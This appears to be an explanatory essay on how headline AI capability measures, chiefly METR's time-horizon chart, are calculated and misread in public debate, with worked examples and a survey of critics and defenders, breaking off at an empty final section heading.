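# How headline measures of AI capability are misread in public debate

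## What the headline numbers measure

Researchers and companies measure what AI models can do by giving them tasks and scoring the results. Most of these measurements interest only specialists, but a few feature heavily in public debate about AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, say that a single chart helped set off calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. The well-known numbers are of three kinds: percentage scores, time horizons, and ratings or indexes.

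### Three families of number

The simplest headline measure is a percentage score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the researcher David Rein describes the usual procedure, in which the model tries the tasks and you count how many it got right. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, against 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The 98% and 72.6% scores don't show that the model is better at mathematics than at using a computer, because nothing makes the two sets of tasks equally hard.

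Another drawback, according to Rein, is that the tasks in one benchmark tend to be of similar difficulty. Models therefore go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them, and researchers then need a new benchmark. This makes progress over many years hard to follow.

The time horizon is meant to get round this by putting very different tasks on one scale, the time they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. A task's human time is how long a skilled person takes to complete it, either measured or estimated by an expert. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its predicted success rate equals a stated level, usually 50% or 80%. In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic,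 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours.

Ratings and indexes have no natural unit. An Elo-style rating comes from pairwise contests between models, and a composite index combines results from many benchmarks through a statistical model. One such index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. The order of the models also depends on the index. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) uses the firm's own Intelligence Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 61, five points below Claude Fable 5.1.

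### How METR computes a time horizon

The time horizon needs the most explanation of the three. METR used the method below to produce the figures it published from March 2025 to May 2026.

METR begins by timing people on a task suite it put together, the collection of tasks used to calculate a score or time horizon. The suite had 170 tasks in the original paper and 228 in a version METR released in January 2026, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. In one of the shortest tasks, a person sees a few file names and picks the one likely to contain a password. In one of the longest, an engineer spends about eight hours trying to repair a neural network's scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent words).

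The people are professionals with about five years of experience on average. They work from the same instructions as the AI, and METR asks them to be quick. For the original paper, they made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For two people, this is the square root of the two times multiplied together, so if one needs an hour and the other four, the human time is two hours rather than the ordinary average of two and a half. Rein told AXRP that METR uses this method because some people take far longer than others and it does not want them to dominate the figure.

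The task times exclude failed attempts. Rein grants that a professional's failure is evidence that a task is hard, but thinks METR would need many more attempts to make good use of it. When a task has no usable time, because nobody tried it or too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this applies to 29% of the 228 tasks, which is a lot of guesswork for a measuring standard.

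Next the model attempts the same tasks. METR connects it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its work step by step, and starts several independent runs of each task. The original paper used eight runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts results, now lists six. A program scores every run, and METR converts the score to a pass or a fail. For tasks with a sliding score, the pass mark is meant to represent human performance. On the eight-hour machine-learning tasks, it is the average score that people reached in runs of seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, where a model gets the points without doing the task. METR's calculation does not include the time the model took.

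METR now has a human time and a success rate for every task. Success rates fall as human time rises, and METR fits a logistic curve to the fall. This is an S-shaped curve, and in this case it runs from near-certain success on very short tasks down to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

In the formula, t is the time a human takes to complete a task, p is the predicted probability that the model completes it, and log is the natural logarithm. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p equals σ(0), which is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the predicted probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

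The same equation is easier to think about in terms of odds:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

If β is 1, a task twice as long as h has odds of one success to two failures, and a task four times as long has odds of one to four. If β is smaller, the odds fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

METR chooses the values of h and β that make the passes and failures it observed most probable. It also gives less weight to tasks from larger families of similar tasks, so that those families don't dominate the result. For example, a task from a family of four counts half as much as a task that isn't grouped with any others.

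What remains is to read off the horizons. Solving the equation for t gives the human time at which predicted success equals any chosen p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4, so the horizon is shorter by a factor that depends on β. In the original paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

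### A worked example

METR first published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025: a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve. The first is h. Putting the second into the horizon formula gives 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), and therefore

β = log 4 / log(137/25) = 1.386/1.701 ≈ 0.81

For a task that takes a human 15 minutes, the difference log 137 − log 15 is 2.21. Multiplying by β gives about 1.80, and σ(1.80) is about 0.86, so GPT-5's predicted success is 86%. For an eight-hour task, t is 480 minutes, the difference is −1.25, the product is about −1.02, and predicted success is 26%.

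The table shows the same calculation for five example tasks from Kwa and colleagues. Each percentage is the curve's value for tasks of that length in general, so GPT-5 might do much better or worse on the task in the row.

| Human time | Example task | Predicted success, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names | over 99% |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 98% |
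| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 90% |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples | 67% |
| 8 hours | Write custom graphics-chip code to make a trading simulator run 30 times faster | 26% |

Nothing special happens at 137 minutes. Success is already slipping well before that point and is still far from zero long after it.

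The formula also produces horizons that nobody has measured. For example, it puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at roughly half a minute. METR does not report horizons at that level because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could swing the result.

The smoothness of the curve is an assumption too. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, they found that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the time they take humans increases, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. The 9-minute row and the 15-minute example both fall in that range, so those predictions are less reliable than the neat arithmetic makes them look.

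METR later revised the GPT-5 estimate by recalculating horizons on the larger January 2026 suite and then, in March 2026, correcting a mistake in the fitting. The old procedure penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. According to METR, the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 137-minute figure is therefore still useful for explaining the method, but it is out of date as a result for GPT-5.

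METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger version of the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed so much of it that it was barely useful for distinguishing between them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

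### Intervals and log scales

A figure like 137 minutes is a point estimate, a single best guess that doesn't show its uncertainty. METR also reports a confidence interval, a range produced by a method that would cover the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, METR gave a point estimate of 162 minutes and a confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes.

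Repeated samples would require building the task suite from scratch each time, which is impractical. METR simulates this with the bootstrap. A computer draws a new suite at random from the existing one, returning each item to the pool, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the curve and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 such samples, picking families of tasks first, then tasks within each family, then individual runs. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons make up the interval. If a model's horizon depends on a handful of tasks, it varies widely with whether those tasks are drawn, and the interval is wide.

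The bootstrap does not account for problems that every redrawn suite shares, such as errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR's analysis treats these times as exact, although some come from only a few attempts and others are estimates. The calculation also assumes that the suite is a fair sample of the wider population of tasks it is meant to represent. For a different population, such as office work in general, the interval does not show how far off the horizon might be.

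Charts of time horizons often have a log scale on the vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. The step from 1 minute to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 minutes to 100, and steady exponential growth looks like a straight line. The log scale is practical because the values range so widely. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2, from 2019, at 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long. On an ordinary axis, the early models would all lie flat along the bottom.

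A log scale can make big differences in hours look small. The point estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350. The estimate sits in the middle of that range on a log scale, because 162 is about 2.2 times 75 and 350 is about 2.2 times 162. In minutes, the range extends 188 above the estimate but only 87 below it.

### What counts as a misreading

A misreading is a conclusion that the measurement does not support, whether it overstates or understates AI's abilities. At GPT-5's 137-minute horizon, its predicted chance of success is only about one in two, and the tasks are mostly software tasks. It would therefore be a misreading to conclude that GPT-5 could do whatever a person does in two hours. It would also be a misreading to conclude that GPT-5 could do nothing longer than that, because its predicted chance of success on the same curve is still about one in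 four for an eight-hour task.

A model's first place on a capability index reflects its results on a set of benchmarks and does not support the claim that it can replace a member of staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

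Misreading, as defined here, is an error in how someone gets from a number to a conclusion, and the conclusion may still be true. Someone who infers from a 12-hour time horizon that AI will soon run month-long projects unaided could turn out to be right, but would need other evidence to support the prediction. A critic can also reject a measure without misreading it, for example because they think METR's tasks are too neat to show much about ordinary jobs.

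## Three views of where the fault lies

Almost everyone who writes about METR's chart agrees that people misread it. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, argues that this is because people attach unintended meanings to a chart once it becomes a meme. Writers agree much less about who is at fault. Some blame readers for ignoring the limits METR set out. Others think METR built and presented the chart in a way that invites misreading. A third group worries more about people who use the chart's flaws as an excuse to ignore real progress.

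### Blaming the readers

In a January note (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa, a lead author on METR's original paper, wrote that he still believed in the core results. But he thought many people overstated how precise the time horizons were and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support.

METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He saw little point in caring whether a new model came out 10% or 20% above the previous best.

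He was just as wary of what people infer about work. Some jobs are only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a 50% horizon is a poor guide to whether AI will automate them. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. Even if the AI needs human help half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

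Kwa then said he stands by the time horizon as a way to turn benchmark results into an intuitive comparison between AI and people. He said each estimate is imprecise, but the estimates cover such a wide range that they still show how fast AI is improving at software and research tasks. He considered the paper's most important numbers to be the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and 2030, the year when the trend would reach one working month (167 hours). He thought the exact horizon of any particular model mattered much less.

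Kwa also defended the amount of data, with some reservations. Making tasks and timing people are both very expensive, so METR did only the work needed to establish the main result. This left too little data for some of the finer analyses, and he was increasingly worried about the shortage of tasks longer than two hours.

Kwa's defense of the trend depends on the log scale. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every model moves up the chart by the same distance and the slope stays the same. He says it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, but he expects the effect to be small because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

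He mentions one exception, which his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR estimates them. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. This matters because the longer tasks are the ones that separate the newest models.

Other METR staff hold a similar view. Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx as telling MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph" in many ways. METR staff interviewed for that article in February 2026 expected the caveats to get lost but still expected the trend to hold.

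### Blaming the measure

Readers are less to blame for losing the caveats if METR's own publicity left them out, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). They admired the tasks and thought the technical paper was mostly careful about its limits, but said that METR claimed far more in its blog and tweets than the study supported. Other people went further still. One tweet predicted that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest mental tasks that take people over an hour.

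Marcus and Davis also objected, more fundamentally, that the vertical axis doesn't make much sense. The chart put GPT-4 at four minutes. But the time needed to count the words in a passage depends on its length, and the time needed to answer a question depends on the question and on what you already know. They thought you could probably assemble one reasonable set of such tasks that takes people 30 seconds on average and another that takes 20 minutes, with GPT-4 getting half of each right. The four minutes would then reflect the choice of tasks as much as the model. They concluded that nobody could use the chart to make meaningful predictions.

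The first part of this argument is strong, and Kwa accepts a version of it, writing in his METR note that horizons in different fields can differ by orders of magnitude. The conclusion about predictions is less well supported. A different set of tasks would give GPT-4 a different horizon, but this would undermine a forecast only if the growth rate also differed, and Marcus and Davis didn't show that it would.

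Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, makes the most thorough attack in *Against the METR graph*, which came out shortly before Kwa's note. He starts with METR's tasks. A program scores all of them, they involve no other people or AI agents, and in few of them does a single mistake have serious consequences. METR acknowledges all this in its paper and even rates its tasks for messiness. Witkin thinks there is a strong case that METR should have led with its chart for the messier half of the tasks, where no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. He suspects that this chart would have had far less impact.

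He is harsher about the human times. METR found most of the people through its staff's professional contacts, and Witkin calculates that there were about three successful attempts per task. METR also paid them by the hour, so they earned more by going slowly, and only the fastest person on each task got a bonus for speed. They were also new to the work. When METR compared them with its own engineers on problems from METR's codebase, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. A task that counts as five hours on the chart might therefore take only one hour for someone who knows the code.

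Witkin also objects to METR's wording. METR's website describes the measure as the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and compares this with tasks that take "humans" days or weeks. Witkin says METR only measured whether AI can sometimes complete contrived software tasks, using completion times from a small group of its staff's peers. If he is right, even someone who repeats METR's own summary is misreading the chart.

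Defenders usually answer that the trend holds even if the hours are wrong. Witkin responds that the errors vary by task. Short tasks can't get much shorter, but long ones might take an expert far less time than METR recorded. Correcting the times would then narrow the range of task lengths and make progress look slower. Models may also have seen some of the answers in training, which would raise their scores on some tasks and not others.

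A rough calculation shows how much the human times could matter. Suppose METR's times are right for the shortest tasks and five times too long for the longest, and that the error grows steadily in between on a log scale. The longest task is then 2,000 times as long as the shortest, instead of 10,000 times. A doubling time of seven months becomes

7 × log 10,000 / log 2,000 ≈ 8.5 months

If the longest times are 18 times too long, the doubling time is about 10 months. Correcting such errors would therefore slow the trend, as Witkin says, but the trend would survive, as Kwa says. This estimate assumes that the error is spread across the whole range. If it is mostly in the longest tasks, it would distort recent progress much more, as Cunningham worries. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found the doubling time robust and the exact horizons less so, but it could not test whether METR had used more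 skilled people on the harder tasks.

Witkin argues that the chart should not change people's views at all. In the comments on the article at Transformer, a publication that covers AI, one reader objected that the chart clearly contains some information, so it should change them at least a little. Witkin stood by his claim. He granted that the chart is decent evidence that AI is getting better at software engineering, but said that everyone already knew this and that the data were too noisy to show how much or how fast.

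The chart seems to deserve some weight. Even an 18-fold error in the human times would leave most of the 3,300-fold gap between GPT-2 and o3. The chart isn't precise enough to distinguish a doubling time of six months from one of ten, but it is still evidence against a doubling time of several years on tasks like these.

Marcus returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, after METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model, at about 16 hours and alarm spread on social media. He accepted for the sake of argument that METR had made the chart carefully, but objected this time to the 50% success rate, which he called a low bar. The forecaster Peter Wildeford had worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph by outgrowing METR's tasks. Marcus replied that the same tasks left plenty of room at 80% success, and more at 95%. He added that the result covered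 only software development.

METR publishes an 80% chart, and putting it first would probably calm some people, but it wouldn't give them much new evidence. Kwa's note explains that METR's curve has too few parameters to fit the 50% and 80% horizons separately. A model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon because its curve gets flatter.

The newest criticism is of how people extrapolate from the chart. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these extrapolations with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that the extrapolations greatly overestimate how long a task AI can complete in real research.

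### Blaming the caveats

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, accepts most of these criticisms but thinks people are too quick to dismiss the chart, as a March 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence explains. By then Cotra had decided that a forecast made only that January for the end-of-year horizon was much too low.

Cotra doesn't take METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The suite had few very long tasks, and the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But doubts about how to reduce the results to a single number don't cancel the model's successes on individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably.

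Cotra also thinks the horizon can make AI look weaker than it is. AI agents wrote a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run), jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but were better than you would expect from a 12-hour horizon. It helped that these jobs had very precise instructions.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a similar point about software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check and don't need many new ideas. It forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on such tasks, but a 90% horizon closer to hours or days. Readers who treat METR's figure as a ceiling on what AI can do would miss the 50% forecast, though anyone excited by that forecast should also consider the 90% one.

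Cotra also argues that large projects are easier to divide than small ones. One person usually has to do a one-hour debugging job alone, because each step depends on the last, but a team can split most of a year-long project into smaller jobs. If AI agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some might manage the project while others did the pieces, and they could keep making progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

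Cotra concluded that no solid trend could any longer rule out the full automation of AI research in 2026. But Cotra still put the chance at 10%, the same as in the January predictions on Planned Obsolescence, and thought it much more likely to happen over the following three to five years.

*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, is more critical of sceptics. It says that people repeatedly underestimate AI because of "exponential blindness". Its example is a paper from University of Pennsylvania researchers, which argued that METR's trend was about to level off. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the same day, and FAI says these effectively debunked the paper. The models were evidence against an immediate plateau, but they don't rule out a later one.

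At least one critic has changed their mind. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the chart had too few points and didn't support predictions of human-level AI before 2030. In 2026 its author added a note at the top that reads "It looks like I was wrong!" The note doesn't explain which arguments failed, so it is better evidence of a change in opinion than of what the chart can support.

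The best reply to Witkin may be that forecasters have to use some kind of evidence. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, said in early 2026 that METR's trend was flawed but still the best single piece of evidence for predicting when AI will automate coding. Witkin would rather have no chart than a bad one, but people who stop using METR's chart will still form some view of how fast AI is improving, and they may base it on worse evidence.

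### Where the views part

The three views differ first on the unit of measurement. Kwa treats the horizon as an amount of human labor that an AI can replace half the time. Marcus and Davis doubt that any such amount exists apart from a particular set of tasks. Cotra finds the unit useful for now but suspects it will stop being useful for tasks that would take one person several weeks, because a team could finish them much sooner.

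Nobody in this dispute defends the exact figure for a single model, but participants disagree about whether the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, objects that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. A METR employee replied in the comments that the exponential trend doesn't depend on METR's choice of curve, since many other curves produce it too. That reply doesn't address the objection, because the other curves would still be fitted to the same 14 tasks in that range.

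They also disagree about how much one can infer about other work from success on these tasks. METR's November 2026 update partly addressed its critics' concerns on this point. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the update's more open-ended tasks but said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

Another question is how far the line can be extended. Marcus compares people who extend it indefinitely to someone who sees a baby double in weight in four months and expects a trillion-pound adult. A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a past trend is no guide to the future unless you can explain what causes it and why that cause will last. Kwa is willing to extend the line to a horizon of one month but calls speculation about the effects of horizons of months or years "fraught".

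Finally, they differ on whether better presentation would help. Witkin's complaints about METR's wording and choice of chart suggest that it would, while METR's staff expect the caveats to disappear anyway. MIT Technology Review, as Newsroom America summarizes it, blames many of the misreadings on the complexity of the measures. But Kwa says METR chose such a basic curve partly to make the method easy to understand.

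## What the hours in a time horizon mean

METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours. The hours refer to how long tasks take a person, but they are easily mistaken for the time the model spends working. On its results page, METR responds to the common misreadings one by one, and some of them are closer to the truth than others.

### Running time

A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 can run by itself for 12 hours. If a model works on a problem for three days without solving it, that doesn't lengthen its horizon.

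The reading is partly right, because the model does work alone. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, which makes very long horizons hard to interpret. In a METR note, Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that the model could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager during a three-year project, or someone who gets none. Kwa says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks of that kind.

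According to METR, AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a model with a 12-hour time horizon usually needs far less than 12 hours to complete a 12-hour task. Agents look up fewer things, produce code faster and often write a program in one go where a person would build it in stages. METR doesn't publish exact times because they depend on the agent's setup and on the company running the model. In September 2025, Rein told the AXRP podcast that agents took roughly 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks and cost no more than about a tenth as much as paying an expert.

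### Whose hours they are

Rein also explained that METR doesn't time random members of the public because they don't do this kind of work, so their times would be of little use for measuring it. METR hired skilled contractors who know the field but not the project. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. It says its times probably overstate how long experts need in their everyday work, because they know much more about the background to that work.

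Familiarity with the code can greatly change how long a task takes. Kwa and colleagues took five real problems from METR's own code and compared the times of contractors with those of the staff who maintain it. One bug took the maintainer 5 minutes and the contractor 81. Another problem took the maintainer 20 minutes and the contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it. Three AI models tried the same problems, and their success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

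The 5-to-18-fold gap that Witkin cites comes from these problems. If the same gap applied to GPT-5's time horizon, its 137 minutes would equal about 8 to 27 minutes for someone who already knows the codebase. Five problems from one codebase are too few to give a reliable conversion, but anyone comparing a time horizon with their own working day should expect familiar work to take them much less time than the horizon suggests.

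METR also times tasks in different ways. For the shortest tasks, which take seconds, it timed its own employees and started the clock only after they had read the general instructions. The contractors' times include reading the instructions. In recordings of 50 attempts, METR found that people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The seven hardest machine-learning tasks count as eight hours because METR gave people eight hours to do them. According to Newsroom America, the human times for the much longer tasks in the November 2026 update are estimates.

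METR's human times leave out failed attempts, which can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. In the same reanalysis, horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were consistently too high or too low by about as much as one person typically differs from another. GPT-5's 137-minute horizon could then be one hour or more than five. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

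METR calculated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for the contractors, although it paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low. Contractors could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to an easier task, and some failed because METR had misjudged their expertise. So a model with a two-hour horizon hasn't necessarily overtaken professionals.

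### Which work the hours cover

METR measured time horizons mostly on software tasks, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do every job that takes a person 12 hours. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the original results, warned that AI agents at the time couldn't reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance.

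A task's length doesn't show how much expertise it requires. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, compared multiplying 67 by 34 by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Both take a few minutes if you know how, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation. Rein replied that METR leaves expertise out on purpose. Other benchmarks already showed that models could answer questions that very few people can, yet the same models often failed at slightly complicated errands. METR wanted to measure what those benchmarks missed, which Rein loosely described as the number of actions a task requires. A longer horizon is therefore better evidence that a model can sustain a long piece of work than that it knows more.

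A long task must also be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one and finish in an hour. It likewise counts searching 10 million words of text for a few facts as a short task repeated many times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only if you remember what you have already tried.

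If a company's AI agents clear a year's backlog of small bugs over a weekend, they have done a year's work, but they haven't demonstrated a one-year time horizon. They may have needed a horizon of no more than an hour or two to do it.

### Half the tasks or half the time

METR says GPT-5's 50% horizon means something between being able to do half of all tasks of that length and having even odds on each one. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

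The difference matters if you plan to rerun the model when it fails. If the model had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts at each would produce at least one success on 98% of the tasks. In METR's breakdown, repeated attempts produced a success on only about two thirds of them.

Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 models. When a model tried the same task several times, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent and their success rates followed a curve like METR's, this would happen only about 60% of the time.

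A 50% horizon therefore depends more on which tasks a model can do than on luck in a given run. If a model has repeatedly succeeded at one kind of job, it is reasonable to expect better than even odds the next time, even if the job is as long as the model's horizon. But the horizon alone doesn't identify which kinds of job the model is likely to succeed at.

### Handing work over

In a METR note, Kwa rejects the idea that you can hand over any task shorter than a model's horizon. Going by GPT-5's curve, the model has about a one-in-seven chance of failing even a 15-minute task. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a mistake would be and how easily someone could spot it.

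How much time a model saves you depends partly on how long its work takes to check, which its time horizon doesn't measure. GPT-5's predicted success rate on a one-hour task is about two in three. Suppose you always notice a failure and then do the whole task yourself. The one-in-three chance of an hour's work adds an average of 20 minutes to the time you spend checking. If checking takes 10 minutes, you spend 30 minutes on average, half of what the task would take you without the model. If checking takes 45 minutes, you spend 65 minutes on average, which is longer than doing the task yourself.

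Kwa says that using time horizons to estimate how much AI speeds up research would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves, which takes much richer data, such as screen recordings. Companies' figures for their own work suggest that the gap between horizons and practical work can be large. Naam calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

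Kwa and colleagues at METR took the 50% threshold from item-response theory, not because 50% is good enough for practical use. Exam designers use this set of methods to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions. They commonly describe a person's ability by the difficulty at which that person has an even chance of answering correctly.

A 50% horizon is also much easier to measure than one at a higher success rate, because a small error in the success rate changes a 50% horizon only slightly but would make a 99% horizon almost meaningless. On GPT-5's curve, lowering the success rate from 50% to 49% makes the horizon only 5% longer. Going from 80% to 79% makes it 8% longer, and going from 99% to 98% makes it 2.4 times as long.

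The stricter 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curves as the 50% horizon, so it isn't an independent test. In the original paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204, and METR takes this as a reason to expect a similar trend at higher success rates. The shared curves weaken that argument, because the two trends would tend to agree even if reliable performance were improving more slowly. Kwa calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" and recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to support it. METR had too few tasks, and a more complicated curve would have been slow to compute because reproducing the results takes about 300,000 separate fits.

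Measuring a 99% horizon would require a different benchmark. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of human time, whereas the January 2026 suite had 228 tasks in total. With 300 tasks, a 99% success rate means three failures. If the tasks were too similar, they might not include the kind that the model would fail in real use.

Measuring a 99% horizon would also require almost every task to be free of faults. If mistakes in the instructions or scoring made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would succeed only 98% of the time, and METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

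### Equal steps on the chart

On METR's log scale, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. They may not be equal improvements in capability, though. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that to judge whether a new model is a big or small improvement, you need a scale like Celsius, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. Lewis thinks no measure of AI capability works like that.

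Nguyen and Fithian tested part of this with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's method assumes that tasks get harder for AI at a constant rate as the logarithm of human time increases. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that could level off but not fall, and used the same one for every model. They also built a version based on item-response theory. It estimates how hard each task is for AI partly from which models solved it, so two tasks that each take people an hour can differ in difficulty. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way.

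They fitted each version to four fifths of the task families and used it to predict results on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every family. Both versions did better than a curve like METR's on all 12 measures of accuracy. For most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from the 26 models taken together.

The spline relating how long a task takes a person to how hard it is for AI is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with task length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian compared a model with a 4-minute horizon to one with a 15-minute horizon and found only small differences in the chance of success at any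 task length.

One possible cause is the time people spend reading instructions, which is a large and variable share of the time that tasks in this range take and may have little to do with how hard they are for AI. Whatever the cause, it mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. The old and new curves are almost the same for the strongest models.

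The item-response version also gives each model an ability score, which isn't in hours or any other natural unit. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores to compare them with METR's chart and found an almost identical result, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. The scores were closer to METR's horizons than the pair's own revised horizons were. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have unintentionally measured something other than a time horizon, and that its results could still be valuable as a measure of ability.

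In their statistical model, raising an AI's ability score by a fixed amount multiplies its odds of success on any task by the same factor. Because METR's chart nearly matches those scores, equal steps on the chart multiply the odds by roughly equal factors. But between 2 and 30 minutes, you can read the chart as an even scale of ability or as an accurate scale of human time, not both.

Equal steps in odds can have very different practical value. Improving the odds of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is a tenfold gain, and so is going from even odds to ten to one. A company automating its invoices would care only about the second improvement, while a mathematician with an open problem and an easy way to check proofs might be delighted with the first.

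## How precise a single result is

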